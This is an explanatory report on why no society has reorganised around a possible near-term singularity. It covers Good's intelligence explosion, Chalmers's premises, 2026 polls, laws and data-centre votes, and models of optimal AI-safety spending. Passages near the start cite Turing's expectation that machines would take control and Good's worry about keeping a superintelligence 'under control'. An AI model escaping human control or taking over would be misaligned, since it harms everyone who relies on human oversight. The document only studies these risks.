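# Why society has not reorganised around a possible near-term singularity

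## The question and the argument behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition within years. Some well-informed people think it could begin within a couple of decades, and that it could either kill everyone or go very well for humanity. The good outcome is called a *positive singularity*, though people disagree about what it would include. Governments have passed some laws and companies pay for some safety research, but no society has shifted enough money, talent, law and political attention to make steering the change its main priority. In this report, "reorganisation" means a shift of that size.

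Whether that is strange depends in part on how good the argument for a singularity is.

### A machine that designs machines

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good, a long-time colleague of Turing's, described how machines could overtake people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would soon lie far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine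 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The philosopher David Chalmers later turned this argument into premises that critics can dispute separately. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Its premises are that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

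He also attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones, such as a nuclear war, active prevention or disinclination. A society that reorganised itself to stop a singularity would be a defeater. Anyone who forecasts a singularity is therefore already guessing how society will respond to the prospect of one.

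Chalmers repeats a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, of how fast the feedback could run. Suppose that human-level machines take over chip design, and that computing speed doubles after every two years of their working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that stopped early could still leave people far behind.

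The arithmetic holds only if every doubling needs the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each one needs *k* times as much work as the one before. After *n* doublings the designers run 2ⁿ times as fast but face kⁿ times the work, so the next doubling takes 2 × (k/2)ⁿ years. If *k* is below 2, the intervals shrink and there is an explosion. If *k* is exactly 2, each doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *k* is above 2, progress slows down. Good's reasoning does not settle which of these holds, and much of the technical dispute is about that.

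The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983, though John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described a point at which existing models of the world stop working, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he expected human-level machines by about 2030 and the singularity around 2045.

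These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". Chalmers distinguished a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and an intermediate sense (the feedback Good described). None is easy to measure. Surveys of AI researchers have usually asked instead when machines will match human abilities. Some other forecasters ask about *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Economists can look for that effect in growth and employment figures. But AI could transform the economy over several decades without an intelligence explosion, so a forecast of transformative AI is not necessarily a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

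Such a forecast, or *timeline*, is best given as probabilities by date. A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they give it. In 2010 Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

### Five claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle about society's calm becomes easier to handle as a list.

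1. A singularity has a substantial chance of arriving within a couple of decades.
2. Its outcome would be extremely good or extremely bad.
3. Effort now can change which.
4. A civilisation puts its main effort where the stakes it can affect are greatest.
5. Our civilisation is not putting its main effort into steering a singularity.

If the first three claims are true, a singularity is plausibly the largest stake that anyone can affect. If the fourth is also true, our civilisation ought to be hard at work on it. The fifth is that it is not, so at least one of the five must be false.

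The phrase "largest stake" implies a calculation of expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an invented example, a singularity has a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and, if it happens, a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people. A large safety programme would cut that 50% to 49%. Its expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 8 million lives. A vaccination programme that costs the same and is certain to save one million lives has one-eighth of the expected benefit, even though the safety programme will most likely save nobody.

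If the probability is 0.1% instead of 10%, the safety programme's expected benefit drops to 80,000 lives, far below that of the vaccines. If the programme has no effect on the outcome, its expected benefit is zero at any probability. Because the factors multiply, a person can end up calm without rejecting any of the first three claims outright. Someone who thinks the chance, the stakes and the power to influence them are each a third of what enthusiasts suppose gets an expected value 27 times smaller.

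Outright rejection is more common in public argument, and claim 1 is the usual target. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a reply to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that superintelligent machines might exist in a hundred years. But he thought this less likely than people commonly suppose, and no reason to neglect war, poverty, disease or climate change. The prices investors pay for long-term assets may also show how strongly they believe claim 1, whatever they say in public.

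Claim 2 goes back to *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), in which the explosion leads either to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". The possibility of extermination is an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity, disruptive for a while and then an ordinary part of life, rejects claim 2 and perhaps claim 1.

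Fatalists reject claim 3. Vinge came close to this view. He wrote that even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", progress would continue, because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also doubted that safety rules built into the machines would help, since he expected strict rules to make a machine less capable and competition to favour the unrestricted versions. But he thought that people, though unable to prevent the singularity, would set it off and so have some influence over how it starts. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the logic of claim 3 by saying that if the outcome were predetermined, "there would be no point in trying to intervene". Many more people hold a weaker doubt,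 that effort could change the outcome but nobody yet knows which effort would improve it.

Claim 4 is hardly plausible as a description of how civilisations behave, because a civilisation does not weigh up options as a single person would. People can accept a prediction and still go to work as usual, or wait for others to look alarmed. Rival companies and states can each see a danger and still press on for fear of the other. These explanations are all compatible with claims 1 to 3, but in each of them the stakes do not determine what a society does. Some readers also take claim 4 to mean that a civilisation *should* act this way. On that reading the five claims are consistent and our civilisation is failing to act as it should, which may be why some people see the situation as a paradox and others see it as ordinary politics.

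That leaves claim 5. A person can reject it by arguing that the reorganisation is already under way, only early and uneven.

### Who has asked

Good thought it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. Forty-five years later, Chalmers complained that universities also neglected the idea, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put people off. He argued only that if there is even a small chance of a singularity, "we would do well to think about" the forms it could take and whether anything can influence them.

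Around 2010, sceptical members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where the Singularity Institute found many of its supporters, put the question more sharply. If the danger was so great, they asked, why were Vinge, Kurzweil and eminent AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky not using all their influence to warn people? They took the calm of informed people as evidence against claim 1. Supporters argued instead that because almost nobody was working on the problem, one more person could make a difference. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post on the same forum, argued that people disbelieve such grand claims because they are quick to suspect anyone who makes them of seeking status. It concluded that Yudkowsky, by talking this way, had made people less likely to help and so had *increased* existential risk.

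Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the fullest statement of the case in his *"Most Important Century" Series* (2021). He argued that advanced AI could automate science and technology, cause an explosion in productivity, and so determine within this century who or what runs a civilisation that might last for billions of years. He found it "very unclear" whether this would be good or bad. He thought the possibility mattered because it could go many ways and people had a chance to affect it, and that it got too little attention and investment.

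Karnofsky admitted that the wildness of the claim was probably the main reason he had doubted it for years. He answered that the alternatives are wild too. If humanity spreads through the galaxy only after another 100,000 years, the difference from his own view is less than a pixel on a timeline of the galaxy, and people alive today still belong to a tiny and peculiar stretch of history. The point is fair, but it doesn't help predict dates, and he conceded that the slower view is less urgent for this generation.

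He needed other arguments for the dates. One was that economic growth cannot continue at its recent rate for even another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not contain enough atoms to sustain it, so people should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse instead. His specific forecasts relied mainly on a method called biological anchors, which estimates the computing power that advanced AI will need by comparison with brains. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Events have since made these forecasts out of date, but they show that when a serious advocate wrote of a "substantial chance" in 2021, he meant a little more than 10% over fifteen years.

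Karnofsky closed the series with *Call to Vigilance*, in which he told readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on, because it was so often unclear which actions would help and which would harm. He advised them to take the few steps that looked good on almost any view and put themselves in a position to do more later. He was still confident that civilisation was not yet up to the challenge. His position is a serious partial answer to the puzzle, because it accepts claims 1 and 2 and attributes the lack of action to how little anyone knows about claim 3. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the series was vague and lacked the rigour it promised. If so, the vagueness matters for this question too, since a society would struggle to reorganise around a claim that is not clearly defined.

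David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists discussion group, complained in the preface to *The Singularity Principles* that people snigger and roll their eyes at the subject, and that it receives "nothing like the attention it deserves". His chapter *The question of urgency* argued that the matter is urgent because machines with human-like general intelligence might arrive as early as 2030. He did not think this the most likely date, but he thought nobody could rule it out. His better argument concerns lead time. Even if the machines are thirty years away, the world may need decades to agree on rules and redirect powerful interests, much as it knew about climate change for decades before it took significant action. On this reasoning, claim 1 does not strictly depend on its "couple of decades", because even a distant singularity is already urgent if preparing for it takes as long as the wait.

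Chalmers asked for thought, Karnofsky for vigilance, and Wood wanted the whole world to adopt twenty-one principles, including one to halt development wherever the others were not upheld. The question of why society has not *reorganised* implies a bigger change than most earlier writers requested. Someone can think the subject deserves far more attention than it gets without thinking it should come before everything else.

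### What counts as inaction

People who complain of inaction may have different situations in mind. Some of those who do nothing do not believe the prediction. Their inaction is not a failure of will, and only evidence or argument about claims 1 and 2 could change it. Others believe the prediction but carry on as before. More evidence would change little for them, and the gap between their beliefs and their conduct is what needs explaining.

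Some people are working extremely hard to build the machines. According to Wood's chapter, they are driven by AI's power to decide whether a company succeeds in its market and whether a state prevails over its rivals, so companies and states invest more and more in it. In one sense, this shows a society taking the singularity very seriously. But building AI and steering it are different tasks, and the first can be well funded while the second is underfunded. Good's paper covers both. It opens with the statement that the survival of humanity depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and includes control as a proviso. Claim 5 concerns only steering, so spending on more capable machines counts against it only where that spending also makes a good outcome more likely.

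## How far society has responded by the end of 2026

Claim 5, that no reorganisation has happened, can be checked against evidence on money, talent, law and political attention. By late 2026 evidence existed on all four, though it was much better for some than others.

### Money and people

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the largest spenders on AI, planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to a Financial Times tally that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. That is a little over 2% of American GDP and about 0.6% of the world's. Not all of it is for AI, since the same data centres also run online shops and email, but the total leaves out what AI companies such as OpenAI pay their staff and everything that Chinese companies build.

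Nobody keeps comparable accounts of spending on AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. In 2022 it estimated that around 400 people worldwide were working directly on those risks, though it thought the number could be between 200 and 1,000. The field has grown since, partly because governments have set up testing institutes and AI companies have hired safety teams. Newer estimates would also be uncertain, because it is unclear what to count as safety work. Engineers who train a chatbot to refuse to help with weapons are doing safety work, but they are also finishing a product, and an estimate that includes them could be several times larger than one that leaves them out.

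Even if safety spending in 2026 were $5 billion, a hundred times the 2020 estimate, it would equal only 0.7% of the four companies' capital plans and about 0.004% of world GDP. A small budget doesn't prove neglect, because research costs far less than data centres and a good outcome may not need much money. But spending has not shifted enough to count as reorganisation.

### Laws

Legislators have done rather more, and the strongest law is the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Act's code of practice lists loss of human control over AI as one of these. So a large jurisdiction already has binding rules about part of the danger in claim 2. But the EU has also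 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Congress had passed nothing comparable by the November elections, so American AI law came from the states. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two sessions of the state legislatures, on subjects from algorithmic discrimination to model development. Cato objects that a New York or California safety law could in practice become federal regulation because its effects would extend beyond the state, though people who want AI steered would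 see that as an advantage.

The main federal step was a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. No court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Democrats then won both chambers of the next Congress in the midterm elections. Some of them called for hearings or restrictions on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national ban on data centres. These were still only proposals by mid-November, and Cato expected broad federal rules to meet resistance from a White House that prefers companies to regulate themselves.

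Other governments have not gone further than the EU. The British government's September update on AI listed no bill on the most advanced models, and a week later a parliamentary committee asked for a comprehensive one. China's newest rules, in force since July, cover AI services that behave like people and do not attempt to steer a singularity.

### Worry

Americans tell pollsters that they are anxious about AI and want their government to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes a typical poll, conducted in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. In it, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten, including most people in both parties, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human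 control. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party with it.

Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that 63% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while 14% were more excited than concerned.

People in most other countries are less worried about AI than Americans are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and half of Italians said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, the highest share in any country surveyed. In the median country it was about a third, and in South Korea 16%. American polls therefore probably overstate how alarmed the world is.

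Such poll questions may also overstate how alarmed Americans are, because respondents don't have to give anything up. The people who told AP-NORC that human control was highly important were about as keen on protecting workers. Most also wanted less environmental harm and a growing economy, and about half wanted the government to promote innovation. Respondents can endorse all of these goals at once, but a government that took human control seriously might have to sacrifice some innovation.

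*Salience* is a stricter test than worry. It means how high an issue ranks when people must choose between issues.

### How 1% and "over half" can both be right

AI ranks low when pollsters compare it with other concerns. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote. That placed it eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. The economy came first with 84%. Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to call AI very important (54% against 34%).

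Gallup's result for AI was lower still. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, listed the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran as voters' leading concerns. According to Cato, AI and data centres ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters between 1 and 19 October, and UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that 50% called the economy "extremely important" and 29% said the same of climate change. Since climate change came last, at least 29% must have called AI and data centres extremely important, which is a large share for an issue ranked so low.

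Very few American voters choose AI when they can name only one issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, fewer than 1% said AI and data centres would matter most in their vote for Congress, Cato reports. After the election Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, called AI "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His figure would be weak evidence on its own, because he gave it at a webinar and works for one party, but the earlier poll, by a newspaper and a university, found nearly the same thing.

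The exit polls seem to contradict this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. According to Cato, 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor. Second-hand reports of CNN's voter poll say 23% of voters nationally called them "crucial".

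Most of the difference comes from the form of the question. The exit pollsters asked voters to rate each issue separately, so a voter could rate any number of issues highly. The percentages for the 16 issues in Pew's table add up to 823%, which means the average voter called about eight of them very important. When a pollster asks for the single most important issue, the percentages can add up to no more than 100%, and an issue that everybody ranks third scores 0%.

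In the same table, AI received 44 of those 823 points, or about 5%. If every voter had picked one issue at random from those they called very important, about one in twenty would have picked AI. In the polls that asked for a single issue, one in a hundred or fewer did. The lists and samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even people who call AI very important usually care more about several other issues.

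"Over half" is also less impressive beside the other exit-poll ratings. According to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When the same pollsters asked voters to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) nevertheless describes data centres as "a top issue" for most voters. Much of the disagreement about the election comes from confusing a major factor with a top issue.

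The pollsters also asked about different things. Pew asked about AI, CBS about AI data centres, and Gallup about both together. Someone who is angry about a data centre being built nearby may never think about AI in general.

| What the pollster asked | Result for AI or data centres | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | 64% said yes | Los Angeles Times |
| How big a factor was it in your vote? | "Major" for over half | CBS News |
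| How important is it to your vote? | "Very important" for 44%, 11th of 16 | Pew Research Center |
| How important is it to your vote? | 10th of 11 | Cato Institute |
| What matters most in your vote? | Under 1% | Cato Institute |
| What drove your vote? | 1% | Mills |

The single-issue figures are the right ones for claim 5, since making something a society's main priority means putting it ahead of everything else. Senior congressional staff also seem to think AI is a low priority for voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of these staff, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

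But politicians can act on an issue that hardly anyone ranks first if nearly everyone agrees on it. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 8% like them. Even Republican voters disliked them by three to one. A candidate who opposes a data centre therefore risks few votes. A campaign adviser quoted by Mills says that Texas governor Greg Abbott and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, who are from opposite parties, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Low salience therefore doesn't rule out new laws. Climate change ranked below AI in Gallup's poll, and a great many laws already address it. Low salience is a bigger obstacle to measures that would make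 voters give up something they care about more, such as jobs or a lower cost of living.

### What people voted against

The clearest public action of 2026 was in local votes on data centres. On 3 November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or declared opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments.

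The ballot results on data centres make the movement against them look broader than it was. Of the 27 measures that passed, 21 were in Ohio, according to Cato. They ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and permission. Such measures are also most likely to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a data centre.

National polls, however, show that the opposition extends well beyond Ohio. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Opposition also grew unusually fast. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) notes that a Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly split, and opposition in Emerson's polling rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% the following summer. If the prospect of a singularity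 were driving this change, it would be early evidence that society was beginning to respond to it.

Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centers concern effects on their own lives and surroundings. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults that let them explain their opposition in their own words. Damage to the environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life (noise, for example) in 15%, general distrust of AI and its industry in 13%, and utility costs in 10%. One of the distrustful respondents wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale, which is at least close to claim 2.

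*Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reports that more than 200 data centres were going up in competitive House districts by June, and that opponents objected to rising electricity bills, water use, loss of farmland and the influence of the tech industry. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans are extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier.

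There is some evidence that the votes were about AI as well as water. CBS News reports that in the exit polls, people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the same webinar as Buchanan that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, though he also warned against dismissing the practical objections as irrational. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they were for surveillance. The buildings may have attracted anger about AI more generally, because few residents can vote on how a company trains its models but these voters could vote on a data centre.

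The correlation in the exit polls doesn't show which came first. Somebody whose electricity bill has doubled may come to dislike AI because of the data centre, and somebody who distrusts large technology companies may dislike both. The free-text answers are better evidence of motive, and people cite local harms in them far more often than distrust of AI. People don't always know or report their real reasons, but distrust of AI would have to be greatly under-reported to reverse that order.

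People who distrust AI tend to describe fears about work, which are different from fear of a singularity. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Los Angeles Times that his first concern was jobs, including his own. He had also thought about robots killing everybody, but said he could do nothing to control where AI went, which is the fatalist's answer to claim 3. Young union members in Michigan worried about the careers they were beginning, and programming students at Stanford had similar fears, Mills reports. Persily, speaking on a panel of specialists, did raise existential risk and said that existing liability law would be inadequate for it, but nothing in the election evidence suggests that many voters shared his concern.

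Whatever the motive, a local ban on data centres does little to steer AI, because companies can build them somewhere else. Cato points to a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia, and to Elon Musk's idea of putting data centres in space. A national ban like the one Sanders proposed would be harder to avoid and might slow development, which would make it a mild form of what Chalmers called a defeater. Even so, the delay would help with steering only if somebody used the extra time for it.

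The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The movement's effect on Congress is uncertain. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This is weak evidence that voters punished boosters, because Republicans in Congress lean towards data centres on average and Democrats lean against them, so any election that went badly for Republicans would have removed many boosters. A better test would compare boosters with other Republicans in equally close seats.

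The August survey gives better evidence on this point. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, according to Talking Points Memo. That is still an association with how people said they intended to vote. In the exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, CBS News reports. Their opposition mattered less to them than their other reasons for supporting the party.

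### How much of the inaction is real

Claim 5 still holds given this evidence, but people often overstate it. Society is not ignoring AI. Europe has a law with real fines, large American states have followed with weaker laws, and most Americans want their government to keep the technology under control. The subject also gets political attention, and candidates for governor have campaigned on data centres.

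Very little of this activity concerns the outcome of a singularity. The European rules on loss of control come closest, but they are a small part of a broader law. The voters who did most to obstruct AI companies in 2026 were mainly protecting their water, bills and surroundings, and many of them might drop their objections if the next data centre were quiet, paid for its own power and stood in another county. Even a generous guess at safety spending is less than a hundredth of what four companies planned to spend on capital in one year.

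So the inaction is real in the sense that no society has made steering a singularity its main aim, and no plausible correction to the figures would change that. It is harder to tell how much of the inaction comes from disbelief, because these pollsters did not ask people how likely they thought a singularity was within twenty years. They asked whether AI was moving too fast, whether it would do harm and whether it had affected people's votes. A voter who ranks AI below grocery prices may not expect a singularity, or may expect one but have a more immediate worry about affording food.

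## How large a response the predictions would justify

Whether voters are wrong to rank AI below grocery prices depends on how large a response the predictions justify. Suppose claims 1 to 3 are true, so that a singularity may well come within a couple of decades, its outcome matters enormously and effort can change it. How much a society should do still depends on the size of the risk, how far effort can reduce it and what else that effort could achieve. A few economists have tried to estimate these quantities.

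### What removing a risk is worth

Government agencies already price small risks of death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower chance of dying, or look at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That $10 million is called the *value of a statistical life*, and American agencies use similar figures.

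In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to a 1% risk of death from AI. At $10 million per life, removing that risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate if the danger is ten to twenty years away, because the payment would be spread over that time. He counts only people already alive. He also regards 1% as cautious, since the median AI researcher in a survey he cites put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

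The $100,000 is the value of complete safety, which no programme offers. If spending removes only part of the risk, it is worth proportionately less:

| Share of a 1% risk removed | Worth per person | Per year over ten years | Share of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100,000 | $10,000 | 12% |
| Half | $50,000 | $5,000 | 6% |
| A tenth | $10,000 | $1,000 | 1.2% |
| A hundredth | $1,000 | $100 | 0.12% |

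These amounts are the most it would be worth paying, and a society should spend less if it can get the same reduction in risk for less. If somebody could remove a tenth of the risk for $5 billion, the right budget for that would be $5 billion.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid doom from AI, even at the lowest probabilities that experts give. This figure is easy to misread because the planner is comparing a risky future with one in which a wonderful outcome is certain. The 10% is the value of that certainty, which nobody can provide.

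The value of a statistical life is also less reliable for larger risks. It measures what people will pay for small changes in risk, and Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, point out that applying it to everyone in a country can easily give a total above forty years of GDP. They cite one estimate in which people value a statistical life at $8.4 million but would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death, presumably because they don't have millions to pay. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger than the risks in many of the studies behind such estimates, so $100,000 may be somewhat too high.

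### Jones's model

To get from the value of safety to a budget, Jones models a typical person who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of life, and β reduces *V* a little because it comes later. At the best level of spending, the gain from one more dollar on safety equals the loss from one less dollar of consumption, or u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*. If even the first dollar spent on safety gains less than the lost consumption was worth, the best amount to spend is zero.

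The answer depends on how quickly risk falls as spending rises, and nobody has measured that. Jones assumes

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how fast money removes it. In his baseline the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP removes half of that half. So the first year's GDP would bring the risk down from 1% to 0.75%, a second would bring it to 0.625%, and no amount would bring it below 0.5%.

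For this baseline, Jones reports optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The figure falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation. He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn parameters, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

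These yearly shares are too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values removing the whole 1% risk at 1.2 years of GDP, but this spending removes only a third of it, which is worth 0.4 years. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of life in years of GDP but measures spending in ten-year blocks of GDP. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the optimal spending is zero. The same correction would bring the optimum to zero in more than three quarters of the random runs.

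The paper is still useful. The mismatch in the baseline is a factor of ten, and the formula depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life, so the results apply to risks ten times larger. Jones's 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk of extinction within ten years, and the 8.3% he gives for a 0.5% risk is right for a 5% risk. Someone who takes the surveyed researchers' median seriously and expects the danger within a decade should find a budget of that size reasonable, but someone who believes the risk is 1% should not.

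Jones's published chapter (2025) repeats his more modest claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considered. This can hold even at a 1% risk, but only if spending reduces risk more than he assumed. The first $310 billion would have to remove about 2% of the removable risk, or 0.01 percentage points. That is roughly three times its effect in his baseline, but it is not an unreasonable hope.

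More hope does not justify unlimited spending, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 proof that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on computer security is never more than about 37% of the expected loss it protects against. The same limit applies to Jones's risk function. In his baseline, the removable half of the risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so the best budget can't exceed 0.22 years in total, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years, however effective the money is. The best budget is below that limit if safety is very cheap, because less is needed, and zero if safety is very expensive.

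All of this assumes that AI development continues. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could greatly speed up growth but might kill everyone. He finds that people should accept fairly large risks if AI also makes them live longer. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. If AI medicine halved that number, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. A one-year pause would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points to save more people alive today than it lost. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, shows that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI. Neither result is an argument against safety research that doesn't delay AI.

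### When there is more than one threat

A government that takes AI seriously also has to think about pandemics and nuclear war. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when the threats are large, it can be a mistake to test each prevention programme separately and fund every one whose benefits exceed its costs.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and at that date. If society has prevented neither, preventing one is worth 40% of consumption, so either programme is worthwhile on its own. But after society has paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption and still costs 35% of it. Their welfare score is −5 if society prevents neither, −4.73 if it prevents both, and −4.62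 if it prevents exactly one. Higher scores are better, so society should prevent only one.

Losses hurt poor people more than rich people. Preventing a second catastrophe therefore does more good if the first has already made people poorer than if the first never happened.

Starting with the worst threat isn't always best, either. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three threats where the best policy is to prevent the two lesser ones and leave the most serious alone. When there are many small threats, preventing all of them may not be worthwhile, even if preventing any one of them would be. If there are a great many, and preventing each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent 17 of them and then stop.

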